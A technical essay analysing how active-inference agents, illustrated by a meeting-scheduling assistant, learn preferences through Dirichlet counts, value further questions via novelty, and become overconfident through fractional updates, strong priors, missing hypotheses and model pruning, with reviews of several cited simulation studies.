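So far, each answer has revealed the person's wish for a day. Often the agent can only infer the relevant state, and then it adds a fraction to each count. In the 2017 process theory, Friston and colleagues increase the count for each starting state by the probability the agent gives that state. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* does the same for the counts that link states to observations, and *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) uses beliefs about two successive states to update the transition counts.

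These fractions add up to one. The total count therefore rises by one at every update, whether the agent has learned anything or not.

Suppose that the assistant has counts of 3 for mornings and 1 for afternoons after two answers of "mornings", so its estimate is 0.75. It now stops asking and places meetings, which the person accepts without comment. In the assistant's model, the person is equally likely to stay silent whether a meeting suits them or not, so silence is no evidence of what they prefer, and exact Bayesian updating would leave the counts at 3 and 1. But the assistant adds its current belief to the counts each day, 0.75 to mornings and 0.25 to afternoons. After a hundred silent days, the counts are 78 and 26, although the assistant has received no new evidence. The estimate is still 0.75, but its standard deviation has fallen from 0.19 to 0.04, and the next real answer will have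 a learning rate of 1/105 instead of 1/5.

Under the update in Friston and colleagues' 2017 theory, the estimate would move as well. Their agent infers the state from the expected logarithm of each probability instead of its mean, which gives less weight to outcomes with small counts. At counts of 3 and 1, the first silent day adds 0.82 to the morning count, although the estimate is only 0.75. After a hundred such days, the estimate has risen to 0.82.

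Real but unreliable answers cause a milder form of the problem. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in five, an answer is worth at most 0.36 of a directly observed wish, but it still adds a full count. Suppose the assistant has counts of 9 for mornings and 1 for afternoons, and hears "afternoons". It judges that the answer is probably a slip, and adds 0.69 to mornings and only 0.31 to afternoons. The estimate for mornings still falls from 0.9 to 0.88, exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but the total count grows too much, so the assistant will give later answers too little weight.

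The estimate also goes wrong if the assistant has to learn how often the person makes mistakes. In version B, where the wish never changes, two answers of "mornings" bring the assistant to 94%. Suppose its counts for the person's reliability are then four right answers and one wrong one, an error rate of 20%. If the person next says "afternoons", the assistant's belief in mornings falls to 80%, so it records 0.8 of a mistake and raises its estimate of the error rate to 30%. When the person says "afternoons" again, the assistant gives the answer less weight and is still 63% sure of mornings. Two answers each way should leave it at 50%, whatever the error rate, but the assistant favours the earlier answers because it used them to judge the later ones.

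Friston and colleagues reduce this risk by updating the counts at the end of each trial. By then their agent has usually seen the cue or the reward, so it knows the starting state and its fractions are close to zero or one. A scheduling assistant could also wait until it learns whether the meeting suited the person. This works only if something reveals what the person wanted, and an assistant that has stopped asking has fewer ways to find out.

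*Federated inference and belief sharing* describes an agent that chooses whether to add the counts at all. It is more likely to do so if the update would increase the information that states and observations carry about each other. That could spare the agent some worthless updates. But an answer that contradicts a sharp mapping blurs it and so lowers this quantity, which means that the agent would be more inclined to leave out the answers that disagree with it. (This is an inference from the formula, and would need testing with people's answers.)

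Fractional counts can also keep an agent from learning to tell states apart. According to *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025), agents with flat starting beliefs struggle to build coherent models from what they observe. The reason may be how counts are updated. If an agent considers two states equally likely, and its counts give each observation the same probability in both, it can't use an observation to work out which state it is in. It adds half a count to each state, so the two remain indistinguishable however many observations it makes.

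### Counting the agent's own behaviour

An agent can keep counts of its own actions and their results, and these counts are more directly self-reinforcing. In *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, the agent counts how often it carries out each policy and uses the tally as its prior for choosing policies. Each time an assistant that keeps such counts acts without asking, its habit of doing so gets a little stronger.

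Friston and colleagues' 2016 simulations show how such a habit can outlast the reason for it. Their maze agent formed a habit of visiting the cue first, because it considered both contexts equally likely while it was learning. They then changed its preferences so that it no longer wanted the reward. When they did this after 16 trials, before the habit was complete, the agent changed its behaviour at once. When they did it after 48 trials, the agent carried on as before, and each repetition strengthened the habit. An assistant could also get into the habit of asking, and keep asking when it no longer needed to.

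Sajid and colleagues' frozen-lake agent learned its preferences by counting the outcomes it encountered, so if it kept falling into a hole, it came to prefer holes. One version also had to learn about its surroundings, which gave it a reason to explore every location, but after five trials it went straight to the hole. The counts clearly outweighed its curiosity, though they were about its own preferences. An assistant's counts about a person would behave the same way only if the assistant's own actions determined what it observed, as in the example of the silent days.

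The longer an agent learns without correction, the more such errors it can make. In *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026) propose that robots and vehicles keep updating their world models from their own experience after deployment. They report good results in a simulated driving task, where a wrong belief soon leads to a visible prediction error. An agent gets no such signal when a person politely puts up with badly timed meetings.

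### When the person's wishes change

Counts only go up. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that the agent therefore becomes ever more confident, which is fine as long as its environment stays relatively constant. People's routines do not. (Ways of making an agent forget come later.)

Suppose the person wants mornings on 90% of days and the assistant has heard a hundred answers in that proportion. Then the person has a child and wants afternoons on 90% of days. The assistant's tally has 80 more mornings than afternoons, and each new answer reduces the gap by 0.8 on average. It needs about another hundred answers before its estimate is even, which would take almost two years at one question a week. If wishes reverse exactly, the assistant always needs about as many answers to get back to even as it had collected before the change.

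An agent may notice that something is wrong much sooner. Friston and colleagues ran their 2016 agent for 64 trials and moved the reward to the other arm after the first 32. The agent had stopped visiting the cue after about 16 trials. After the switch, it went to the wrong arm four times before checking the cue again. The starting counts explain this behavior reasonably well. Sixteen trials take the counts from 8 and 8 to 24 and 8, an estimate of 75%. By trial 32 they are 40 and 8, or 83%, and four trials on the other side bring them to 40 and 12, or 77%. So the agent resumed checking when its estimate had fallen nearly to the 75% at which it had stopped. By the same arithmetic, every three extra trials before the switch add about one wrong trial after it.

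The agent recovered quickly, after four errors, but the maze made this easy. Whenever the agent chose the wrong arm, the missing reward was 98% reliable evidence of the mistake. An assistant could recover in the same way if the person complained about each bad meeting, but if the person says nothing, the assistant has no contrary evidence to count.

Sajid and colleagues swapped the goal and a hole on a three-by-three frozen lake five times in 500 episodes. One of their agents, a Bayesian reinforcement learner, kept counts of where the reward was, starting from 1. It learned the layout within the first 20 episodes but took about 40 to recover from the first swap, and longer after each later swap because of the counts it had accumulated. The active-inference agent recovered after a single episode. Over the whole run, the counting agent averaged 64 points out of 100 and the active-inference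 agent averaged 99.

The active-inference agent did better because its designers had given it a different model, which treated the goal's location as a hidden state with two possible values. One surprising result was enough for it to infer that the layout had switched, whereas the reinforcement learner had to outweigh its old counts with new evidence. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner with explicit beliefs about contexts might do as well.

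This suggests that a scheduling assistant should represent a change of routine as a hidden state, so that it can drop an old belief without first gathering enough new observations to outweigh the old counts. But the frozen-lake agent knew in advance that there were only two layouts. A designer can include routines for a new job or a new baby, but this approach doesn't fit someone who slowly comes to dislike early meetings, because they don't switch routines on any particular day.

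## How the value of another question fades

Under the agent's model, each answer moves the estimate less as the Dirichlet counts grow, so the agent expects to learn less from each further question. In version A of the scheduling example, where a question's only value is its novelty, the number of questions the agent asks depends on how fast novelty falls.

Suppose the assistant gives mornings a probability of 50% for tomorrow. It may know that the person is evenly split, in which case tomorrow is a coin toss and another answer would teach it nothing about the share. Or it may know nothing about the share, in which case an answer would help. Novelty tells these cases apart by subtracting one entropy from another:

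$$\text{novelty}=H\big[\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[H[\theta]\big]$$

Here H is the entropy of the next answer, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. The left-hand term is the entropy of the average prediction. The right-hand term is the entropy that would remain if the assistant knew the share, averaged over its belief about the share. If the assistant knows that the person is evenly split, both terms are 0.693 nats and the novelty is zero. With one count on each side, the average prediction still has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the average entropy is only 0.5, because many of the shares the assistant considers possible would make the answer fairly predictable. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the value of the first question in version A.

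### Exact and approximate formulas

Kandemir and Çelikok give a closed form for any number of outcomes. Let $a_i$ be the counts and N their total. Then

$$\text{novelty}=\sum_i\frac{a_i}{N}\,f(a_i)-f(N),\qquad f(x)=\psi(x+1)-\ln x$$

Here, ψ is the digamma function. For a whole number x, $\psi(x+1)$ is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1x$ minus 0.5772, which gives f(1) = 0.4228, f(2) = 0.2296 and f(3) = 0.1575. With counts of 1 and 1, the novelty is f(1) − f(2), or 0.193. After one answer of "mornings", the counts are 2 and 1, and the novelty is ⅔ f(2) + ⅓ f(1) − f(3), or 0.137.

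For large x, f(x) is close to 1/(2x). Putting this into the formula for K possible outcomes gives

$$\text{novelty}\approx\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

With two outcomes, this is one over twice the total count. The approximation is 30% too high at counts of 1 and 1, 5% too high at 5 and 5, and less than 3% too high at 10 and 10. It needs every count to be large, not just the total. If the assistant starts with one count on each side and only ever hears "mornings", the afternoon count stays at 1, and the approximation remains about 18% too high however many times it hears that answer.

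Simulations often use a shortcut instead of the digamma function. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) assigns each possible outcome the value $\tfrac12(1/a_i-1/N)$ and averages these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The average is exactly (K − 1)/(2N), which is the large-count approximation, so the shortcut is accurate in the same range.

The shortcut fails badly for small counts. With a count of 1/64 for each answer, it gives the first question a value of 16 nats. A yes-or-no answer can't provide more than 0.693 nats of information, and the exact novelty is 0.668. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that novelty never exceeds (K − 1)/(N + 1), but the shortcut exceeds this bound whenever the total count is below 1.

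### Curiosity under three priors

The three priors from the last section all start with an estimate of 0.5, but the novelty of asking a question differs greatly between them. The table gives the exact novelty of the next question, in nats, when every answer is "mornings".

| Starting count on each side | Before any answer | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.668 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
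| 1 | 0.193 | 0.137 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The assistant that starts with counts of 1/64 expects to learn by far the most from its first question, but after one answer it expects to learn less than half as much from the next question as the assistant that started with counts of 1. The 1/64 prior makes a fixed habit almost certain, so the first question is nearly as informative as asking which of two fixed wishes the person has, and the answer leaves little to learn. The assistant that started with counts of 1 has more left to learn because it still considers many different shares possible after one answer.

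Counts of 100 produce the opposite pattern. The assistant has very little curiosity, but it lasts because two answers barely change a total of 200.

Novelty can also rise. If the assistant with counts of 1/64 hears "mornings" and then "afternoons", the second answer raises the novelty of the next question from 0.054 to 0.191 nats, because the two answers together rule out the fixed habit it believed in. The agent never expects an answer to make the next question more valuable on average. But this average weights each answer by the probability the agent gave it, and it gave "afternoons" only 1.5%.

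### From a cost to a number of questions

Together with a penalty per question, these values determine how many questions the assistant asks. The next table compares the results from the exact formula and the shortcut, assuming that every answer is "mornings" and that the assistant follows its stopping rule exactly.

| Starting count on each side | Penalty 0.1, exact | Penalty 0.1, shortcut | Penalty 0.02, exact | Penalty 0.02, shortcut |
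|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant that starts with counts of 1/64 is the most curious at first. With the exact formula, it asks far fewer questions than the assistant that starts with counts of 1, but with the shortcut it asks more. The shortcut depends only on the total count, which is always slightly lower for the assistant that started with 1/64, so that assistant always appears more curious. Two programmers could give their agents the same model, prior and penalty but use different formulas, and one agent would ask 3 questions while the other asked 25.

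Stopping after three questions can be a serious mistake if the person wants mornings on only 60% of days, as in the last section. At a penalty of 0.02, the assistant with counts of 1/64 asks at least three times, and it would keep asking if the answers were mixed. But the first three answers agree 28% of the time, and then it stops with an estimate of 99.5% or 0.5%.

When both counts are reasonably large, the assistant asks roughly as long as 1/(2N) exceeds the penalty c, where N is the total count. It therefore stops when N reaches about 1/(2c), which is 25 at a penalty of 0.02 and 250 at a penalty of 0.002. Prior counts add to N just as answers do, so at the higher penalty an assistant that starts with a total of 25 never asks. At the lower penalty, even the assistant with prior counts of 100 on each side asks 50 questions before it stops.

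The total count at which the assistant stops is therefore inversely proportional to the penalty. The standard deviation of its belief shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the total count, so a question loses value faster than the estimate gains accuracy.

### Information that does not run out

State information gain also fades if the hidden state never changes. In version B, two agreeing answers reduced the value of the next question from 0.193 to 0.045 nats. But many hidden states do change, so there is always something new to find out about them.

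Suppose the assistant asks each day what the person wants that day, and its model treats the day's wish as a hidden state. After several years it knows for certain that the person wants mornings on 70% of days, so the novelty of another answer is zero. But a truthful answer still gives 0.61 nats of information about today's wish, and an answer that is wrong one time in five gives 0.16. Both exceed a penalty of 0.1 for asking, so the assistant asks every day for as long as it runs. The question is useful when the assistant has a meeting to schedule, but when the calendar is empty, it interrupts the person to learn something that makes no difference.

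Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this kind of curiosity can make an agent keep losing reward at a constant rate, even if it knows all the true probabilities. This happens because the state term keeps favouring an action with unpredictable results over a better action with predictable ones. They connect this to the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent keeps watching a screen of random images because it never learns to predict the next one.

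Some formulations count novelty twice because state information gain can already contain it. This happens when the unknown parameters are transition probabilities and the agent can see each state directly. The state term is then the whole entropy of the predicted next state, which by the definition of novelty equals the average entropy plus the novelty. For example, with counts of 1 and 1, the state term is 0.693 nats, made up of 0.5 for randomness that no amount of learning would remove and 0.193 for uncertainty about the probabilities. An agent that adds a separate novelty term counts the 0.193 again and gets 0.886.

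The active-inference agent that Kandemir and Çelikok analyse adds a separate novelty term for transitions. They follow Schwartenbeck and co-authors (2019) and Da Costa and co-authors (2020), who introduced a separate term for information about the likelihood. That term is legitimate for the likelihood because an observation can give information about the parameter even when the state is known. For transitions, an observation gives no further information about the parameter once the next state is known, so a strict derivation leaves the extra term out. Counting novelty once instead of twice would change none of Kandemir and Çelikok's results, but it could change how many questions an assistant asks, since doubling novelty has the same effect on a pure-novelty agent as halving the penalty.

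### Curiosity in a maze

The maze simulations in *Sophisticated Inference* show what an agent does when novelty is its only reason to move. A simulated rat explores an eight-by-eight grid in which some squares give it a mild shock. It can see where it is but doesn't know which squares give shocks, and it starts with counts of 1/64 for both "shock" and "no shock" on every square. It prefers to avoid shocks but has no preferred location. In 64 moves, updating its counts after each one, the rat visits nearly every square and avoids those it has already seen.

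Friston and colleagues then replaced expected free energy with expected cost alone, which removed the novelty term. The rat made one move, went back to its starting square and stayed there for the rest of the run. It had found that square to be safe, and its score no longer rewarded learning about the others.

The comparison shows that the novelty term drives the exploration, but the shortcut seems to make that term so strong. The simulation scores a safe outcome as −1 and a shock as +1, with lower scores preferred. The rat considers both equally likely on an unvisited square, so the expected score there is 0, about 1 nat worse than staying on a square where it has just been safe. The shortcut gives the unvisited square 16 nats of novelty, which is enough to outweigh this difference, but the exact formula gives only 0.668. A rat using the exact formula would therefore also have stayed put,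 though a rerun would be needed to confirm this. The figures suggest that anyone who sets an assistant's penalty by trial and error with the shortcut should check it again with the exact formula.

In a further simulation, the rat also wanted to reach the centre of the maze. It had five attempts of eight moves each and planned four moves ahead. After four attempts, it had learned enough to take the shortest safe path. This time it explored only the part of the maze around that path and left the rest unknown. That was efficient, because the rat had one fixed goal and had found the best way to reach it. An assistant that behaved in the same way would learn enough about a person to find an acceptable time for meetings and might never ask about the alternatives. (Carrying the result over to people is an inference.)

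### When the answer helps with the next choice

A question's value also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Friston and colleagues ran 32 trials of a T-maze, with two moves per trial and a cue that was right 95% of the time. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always in the left arm. As in the earlier mazes, the cue became less informative as the rat's counts grew.

A rat that planned both moves stopped consulting the cue at trial 16, and one that considered only its next move stopped at trial 10. The short-sighted rat collected the reward directly for more of the run, but only because the reward happened to stay where it was. With a penalty of one nat on the cue, the rat that planned ahead consulted it until trial 12, while the short-sighted rat never left the starting point. It didn't consider that the cue would let it choose the correct arm afterwards, so the information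 alone had to outweigh the penalty.

An assistant that weighs the novelty of one answer against one interruption is short-sighted in the same way. If it asked about a day on which it had to schedule a meeting, the answer would help it schedule that meeting correctly, even if the answer no longer had any novelty.

### People who pay for an answer

In *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) had 25 participants choose, on each of 120 trials, between a path that always gave six apples and a path that gave between none and twelve. The uncertain path varied randomly between generous and poor from trial to trial. On some trials, the experimenters let participants first pay a ranger one apple to find out which it was. Participants received more money at the end if they had collected more apples.

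The task involves both kinds of information. The trial type is a hidden state that changes at random, so the ranger's answer is as informative on the last trial as on the first. The number of apples the uncertain path gives on each type of trial depends on parameters, which participants gradually learn. Zhang and colleagues call uncertainty about the parameters "ambiguity" and uncertainty about the state "risk", although both words have other meanings in the formula for expected free energy. Their model gives separate weights to each kind of information and to reward.

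In a simulation with all three weights set to 1, the agent at first asked the ranger to gain information and tried the uncertain path to learn its reward. Later it still asked, but mainly because the answer led to more apples. Participants also strongly favoured asking, and the active-inference model fitted their choices better than two reinforcement-learning models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

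The preference for asking is weak evidence of curiosity, however, because a participant who cared only about apples and had learned the average rewards would ask every time. The uncertain path gives 9.6 apples on average on generous trials and 2.4 on poor ones. Someone who never asks therefore gets six apples per trial on average, whichever path they take. Someone who asks and then picks the better path gets 7.8, or 6.8 after paying the ranger.

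Participants sometimes took the uncertain path even after the ranger had told them it was a poor trial. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as curiosity about what reward the path would give. These choices could also be occasional slips, which a softmax with moderate precision would produce without any curiosity. If participants were curious about the parameters, they should make these choices less often as they learn the rewards, whereas slips should continue at about the same rate.

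The researchers also recorded brain activity with EEG. Signals over several regions differed between the first and second halves of the experiment, which they link to uncertainty about the parameters. Signals also differed between trials with and without an answer from the ranger, which they link to uncertainty about the state. But participants were also more practised and more tired in the second half. The researchers did not correct for the large number of comparisons when tracing signals to brain regions, and eLife's assessment describes the data as "useful but incomplete". The study provides better evidence that a model with separate weights can describe people's choices than that the brain computes the two quantities separately.

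One of the simulated agents failed in a way that matters for an assistant. Its learning rate was high, so each outcome added a large amount to its counts. It could get permanently stuck on the safe path if the uncertain path gave poor rewards on the first few generous trials. Large additions make novelty fall quickly, just as small starting counts do, so a few unlucky outcomes can leave the agent with a poor estimate and little curiosity to correct it.

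## Overconfident priors and wrong models of how people answer

Because an agent values a question using only its own model, it can't expect to learn what that model rules out. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, define expected information gain as an average over the observations that the agent itself predicts. For a hidden state, such as the wish in version B of the scheduling example, the average is

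$$I=\sum_h p(h)\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(o\mid h)\,\|\,P(o)\big]$$

Here p(h) is the probability the agent gives to wish h, P(o | h) is the probability of answer o if h is the real wish, and P(o) is the agent's overall probability of that answer. The divergence is the average amount by which one answer would raise the log probability of h if h were true. The agent multiplies that amount by p(h), so a wish with probability zero adds nothing to the value of a question, and a wish with a tiny probability adds almost nothing, however much the answer would reveal.

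### A wish with a low prior

Suppose that the answers in version B are right 70% of the time, that the assistant's model uses this figure, and that each question carries a penalty of 0.02 nats. At even odds, the first question has an expected information gain of 0.082 nats, which exceeds the penalty, so the assistant asks it. At the earlier penalty of 0.1 nats, it would never ask.

Suppose the person wants afternoons but the assistant gives that wish a prior probability of 0.001. The assistant then calculates an expected information gain of about 0.0003 nats from the first question, so it never asks. If we knew the person's real wish, we would expect one answer to raise the log probability the assistant assigns to it by 0.34 nats, about a thousand times as much. The assistant's figure is smaller because it weights that gain by the 0.001 probability that the person wants afternoons.

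More reliable answers would hardly help. The assistant's belief contains only 0.008 nats of uncertainty, so even an answer that was never wrong could remove no more than that.

A moderate amount of evidence would correct this prior. The odds start at 999 to 1 against afternoons. Each answer of "afternoons" improves them by a factor of 7/3, and each answer of "mornings" reverses one such improvement. The assistant gives "afternoons" a probability of 47% when it is eight answers ahead and 67% when it is nine ahead. If the person wants afternoons, reaching a lead of nine would take 22 or 23 questions on average. The assistant doesn't ask any of them, so the person would have to volunteer the answers. If those answers put "afternoons" five ahead, its probability would reach 6.5% and the assistant would start asking.

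A prior of 0.001 is reasonable if only one person in a thousand wants afternoons, since an assistant that never asks then serves the other 999 correctly without interrupting them. But if one person in ten wants afternoons, the first question is really worth 0.030 nats, which is more than the penalty, and the assistant fails to ask because it is certain too early.

A designer can't tell which case applies by looking for faults in the assistant's reasoning. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) distinguish failures of inference from failures of the model it uses, and suggest that much of the behaviour psychiatrists call pathological comes from the model. Their paper is about addiction, but they cite general theorems showing that any behaviour describable by a loss function is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. A designer can therefore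 always find a prior that makes the assistant's silence rational. Whether that prior is good depends on facts about people, which the designer has to check separately.

### Trusting answers too much

An assistant that starts from even odds can still become certain too soon if it overestimates how often the person answers correctly. Suppose it assumes the person is right 95% of the time when the real figure is 70%. After two agreeing answers, its belief rises to 99.7%, although the answers justify only 84.5%.

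The next table compares this assistant with one that uses the real reliability. Both start from even odds, incur a penalty of 0.02 nats per question and follow the stopping rule exactly. Opposite answers cancel, so each assistant stops when the answers favouring one wish outnumber those favouring the other by a large enough margin.

| Assumed reliability | Lead at which it stops | Its belief when it stops | Real chance that it is right | Average number of questions |
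|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 answers | 96.7% | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 95% | 2 answers | 99.7% | 84.5% | 3.4 |

The overtrusting assistant estimates its chance of error at about one in 360, when it is about one in six. It values the next question at 0.007 nats instead of the correct 0.044.

In principle the answers could expose the mistake, because two answers disagree 42% of the time, when under the assistant's model they should disagree less than 10% of the time. But in the other 58% of cases the first two answers agree, and the assistant stops before it has seen any disagreement.

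Whether disagreement would change anything depends on how the designer represents the error rate. If the designer fixes it, experience cannot update it. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* calls this an infinitely precise hyperprior. The paper applies the term to an agent's survival preferences, but a fixed error rate is the same kind of thing. Suppose instead that the assistant gives equal probability to a reliability of 70% and one of 95%, and updates its beliefs about the reliability and the wish together. Two agreeing answers then make it 94% confident about the wish. It expects the next answer to provide 0.047 nats of information about the wish alone, so it asks again. Allowing for error in its estimate of the person's reliability is enough to keep it asking, even if it doesn't know the right figure.

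An assumed error rate, whatever its value, can't describe a person who answers out of politeness. Someone who thinks that mornings suit the office may say "mornings" every time, whatever they want. At an assumed reliability of 70%, four such answers raise the assistant's confidence that the person wants mornings to 97%. The answers carry no information about the person's wish, because they would have been the same either way, but the assistant's model doesn't include that possibility.

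### When the true wish is not on the list

A wish missing from the assistant's model has a prior of zero, the extreme case of a low prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the wish's probability stays at zero whatever the user answers, and the assistant divides all its belief among the remaining wishes.

Suppose the assistant uses version B's model, in which the person always wants mornings or always wants afternoons and answers correctly 70% of the time. The person is actually as version A describes, wanting mornings on 60% of days and truthfully saying what they want for the day in question. The assistant treats the changing answers as mistakes. Its belief moves towards the hypothesis whose predicted answer frequencies diverge less from the real ones. The divergence is 0.023 nats per answer for "always mornings" and 0.192 for "always afternoons", so the belief drifts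 towards mornings. After a hundred answers in this proportion, the assistant would give odds of about 23 million to one that the person always wants mornings.

At a penalty of 0.02, the assistant stops asking once one answer leads the other by four, which takes about 13 questions on average. It then assigns 97% probability to mornings in 84% of cases and to afternoons in the rest, and both beliefs are wrong. If the person were evenly split, no hypothesis would be closest to the truth, but the assistant would still stop with 97% confidence in one of them, after 16 questions on average.

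The nearest hypothesis is the one that best predicts the person's answers, but acting on it may serve them badly. Someone who would rather settle everything by email might still say "mornings" nine times out of ten when the assistant offers only two times of day. The assistant would become very sure that the person wants morning meetings, and every meeting it scheduled would be unwelcome.

One response is to let the agent add hypotheses. *Supervised structure learning* (2023) describes how an agent can do this from the bottom up, using free energy to choose between its present model and an enlarged one. But the comparison can take a lot of data. Suppose the assistant compared version B's model with one that allows any share of mornings. After 50 answers, 30 of them "mornings", the two models would account for the answers about equally well. After 100 answers in the same proportion, long after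 the assistant would have stopped asking, the more flexible model would be ahead by only 2.3 to 1.

Any list of wishes also seems bound to be incomplete. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about many outcomes they never get to show an attitude towards. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. Asking helps with some of these outcomes, but an assistant can't ask about one that neither it nor the designer has thought of.

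De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. If an observer knows that someone wants to avoid the flu and believes that vaccination helps, the observer can infer that they will want the vaccine. Similarly, if an assistant learned that a person wants mornings because, say, they collect a child from school at three, it could infer that a call at half past three is a bad idea, even if "no calls at pick-up time" was never on its list. This seems right to me for everyday wishes, but the assistant now needs a model of the person's reasons, and that model can have gaps too. De Font-Reaulx gives a philosophical argument and a formula for computing such values, but no experiment.

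### Pruning a hypothesis that was true

An agent may also start with the right hypothesis and delete it. Models with many parameters tend to fit noise, so researchers often have agents simplify their learned models. The usual method is Bayesian model reduction, which compares the full model with simpler versions after the data have been collected. For each simpler version, the agent changes the prior and uses a formula to calculate the resulting posterior and evidence, without having to learn again. It keeps the simpler version if the evidence favours it.

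*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) gives settings for removing redundant hidden states. Every state has a prior count of 1 in the full model, and a state considered for removal has a prior count of 0.001 in the reduced model.

These numbers make pruning very easy in version A. With one prior count on each side, the probability of n answers of "mornings" in a row is 1/(n + 1). With a prior count of only 0.001 for afternoons, as in the reduced model, it is close to 1. The odds in favour of the reduced model are therefore about two to one after a single answer and four to one after three. A designer who required odds of 20 to 1 would have to wait for 20 such answers in a row.

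Suppose the assistant prunes after three agreeing answers. Its counts change from 4 and 1 to 4 and 0.001, and the novelty of the next question falls from 0.084 nats to 0.0016. At a penalty of 0.02, it then asks no more questions, whereas without pruning it would have asked at least 17 more. Yet someone who wants mornings on 80% of days has a 52% chance of giving three agreeing answers.

The small count still lets the program correct its estimate. A single "afternoons" would raise the pruned count to 1.001 and the estimate for afternoons to 20%, but the person would have to say it without being asked. If the program deletes the state altogether, even that would not help.

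In *Bayesian model reduction* (2018), simulated agents learned a rule by looking at three coloured circles. They reasoned better when they pruned their models after each piece of feedback, and the simpler models generalised better to new data. But pruning is best suited to a rule that holds on every trial. People's wishes have exceptions, and until an exception comes up, the parameter for it looks much like a redundant one.

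Some forms of reduction may counter overconfidence. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (2024), agents update their transition model every 18 to 30 steps, then compare it with a reduced version made by dividing the learned values by 1.25 before applying a softmax. They keep whichever version has more evidence. If those values are log probabilities, the reduced version is flatter and less confident.

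An agent can also look for evidence before it prunes. In their 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues add a third kind of information gain to expected free energy, the information an observation is expected to provide about which model is right. The assistant with three answers of "mornings" would then keep both models open at odds of four to one. It would ask again, because the next answer would be expected to provide 0.067 nats of information to distinguish them. This is a good reason to postpone pruning, but it doesn't help the agent find a hypothesis that was never in the set, since the agent still averages over the models it has. The method assumes that the agent already knows how the game works and has a set of candidate rules to eliminate.

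### When agreement passes for accuracy

An agent could protect itself by checking how far to trust its model of a person before relying on it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into agents that play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

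Each agent gives its partner's expected free energy a fixed weight between 0 and 1, called the empathy parameter, and gives the remaining weight to its own. An agent doesn't know its partner's empathy parameter, so it estimates that value along with the partner's general bias towards cooperating, tendency to reciprocate, and precision in making choices.

The agent makes these estimates with a particle filter:

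1. It starts with many particles, each a complete guess at the partner's four parameters, all with equal weight.
2. When the partner moves, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that the particle gave to that move, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
3. It predicts the next move by averaging the particles' predictions according to their weights.

An information term raises the value of an action according to how much the agent expects to learn from the partner's next move about the hidden parameters, including the partner's concern for others. This gives the agent some reason to test its partner. The authors acknowledge that they have not isolated the term's effect on behaviour.

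The check is a gate that mixes two predictions, one from the particles and one from a static model that assumes the partner follows its own payoffs. The mix depends on a reliability score, which is high when the weight is concentrated on a few particles and low when it is spread evenly. Albarracin and colleagues recommend this design on the principle that an agent should trust its model only when the model has proved reliable.

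Agreement among particles is a doubtful basis for confidence, because the weights only compare the particles with each other. Suppose one particle predicts cooperation in 90% of rounds and another in 80%, but the partner cooperates half the time. After ten cooperations and ten defections, the 80% particle outweighs the other by 315 to 1. The score would be close to its maximum for a prediction that is off by 30 percentage points. As with the missing wish, the correct hypothesis is not among those being compared.

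The paper's algorithm has no step that would repair this. It only reweights its original particles, so the weight tends to gather on a few of them over successive rounds, whether or not any of them is right. Many particle filters also resample, replacing particles that have little weight with copies of heavier ones, often slightly altered so that the filter can reach values it did not start with. Simply adding resampling here would create another problem, because it normally makes all the weights equal again, and the gate would treat equal weights as a sign of unreliability.

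These simulations have two possible moves and particles spread over a wide range, so some particle will probably be close to the truth and the danger may be small. The danger should grow with the number of ways a partner can differ from what the designer imagined, and people can differ in many ways.

Particles can also make the same correct predictions for different reasons. The formula for the partner's probability of cooperating adds the partner's general bias and the effect of its concern for others, so a strong bias with little concern can predict the same moves as a weak bias with a lot of concern. Observing the next move can't distinguish two such particles, so the information term assigns no value to trying. Similarly, an assistant that correctly predicts the answer "mornings" may not know whether the person likes mornings or is being polite.

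Albarracin and colleagues do not report a test in which the particles agree and are wrong. They show that the agent's uncertainty about the partner's bias, reciprocity and precision shrinks over time, and the February version of the paper describes this as well-calibrated learning. Shrinking uncertainty isn't evidence of calibration, for the reason just given. Their best evidence of accuracy is a Brier score of 0.001, where 0 is perfect, for predictions about a partner that always defected, which is about the easiest kind of partner to predict.

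The same test shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a good score. The agent, which had an empathy parameter of 0.6, predicted its partner's defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

Learning about the partner had only a small effect on cooperation, and the direction of the effect changed between versions of the paper. In the February version, learning lowered mutual cooperation from 45.0% to 43.2% at an empathy parameter of 0.2, and from 87.0% to 85.6% at 0.3. That version attributes the drop to agents with little empathy, which exploit a partner more readily once they know it will cooperate. The revised version reports that learning modestly increases cooperation when the partner is cooperative, most of all near the point where cooperation starts to take hold. In both versions, the agent's own empathy parameter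 matters far more. Agents that could model their partner but gave its welfare no weight hardly cooperated.

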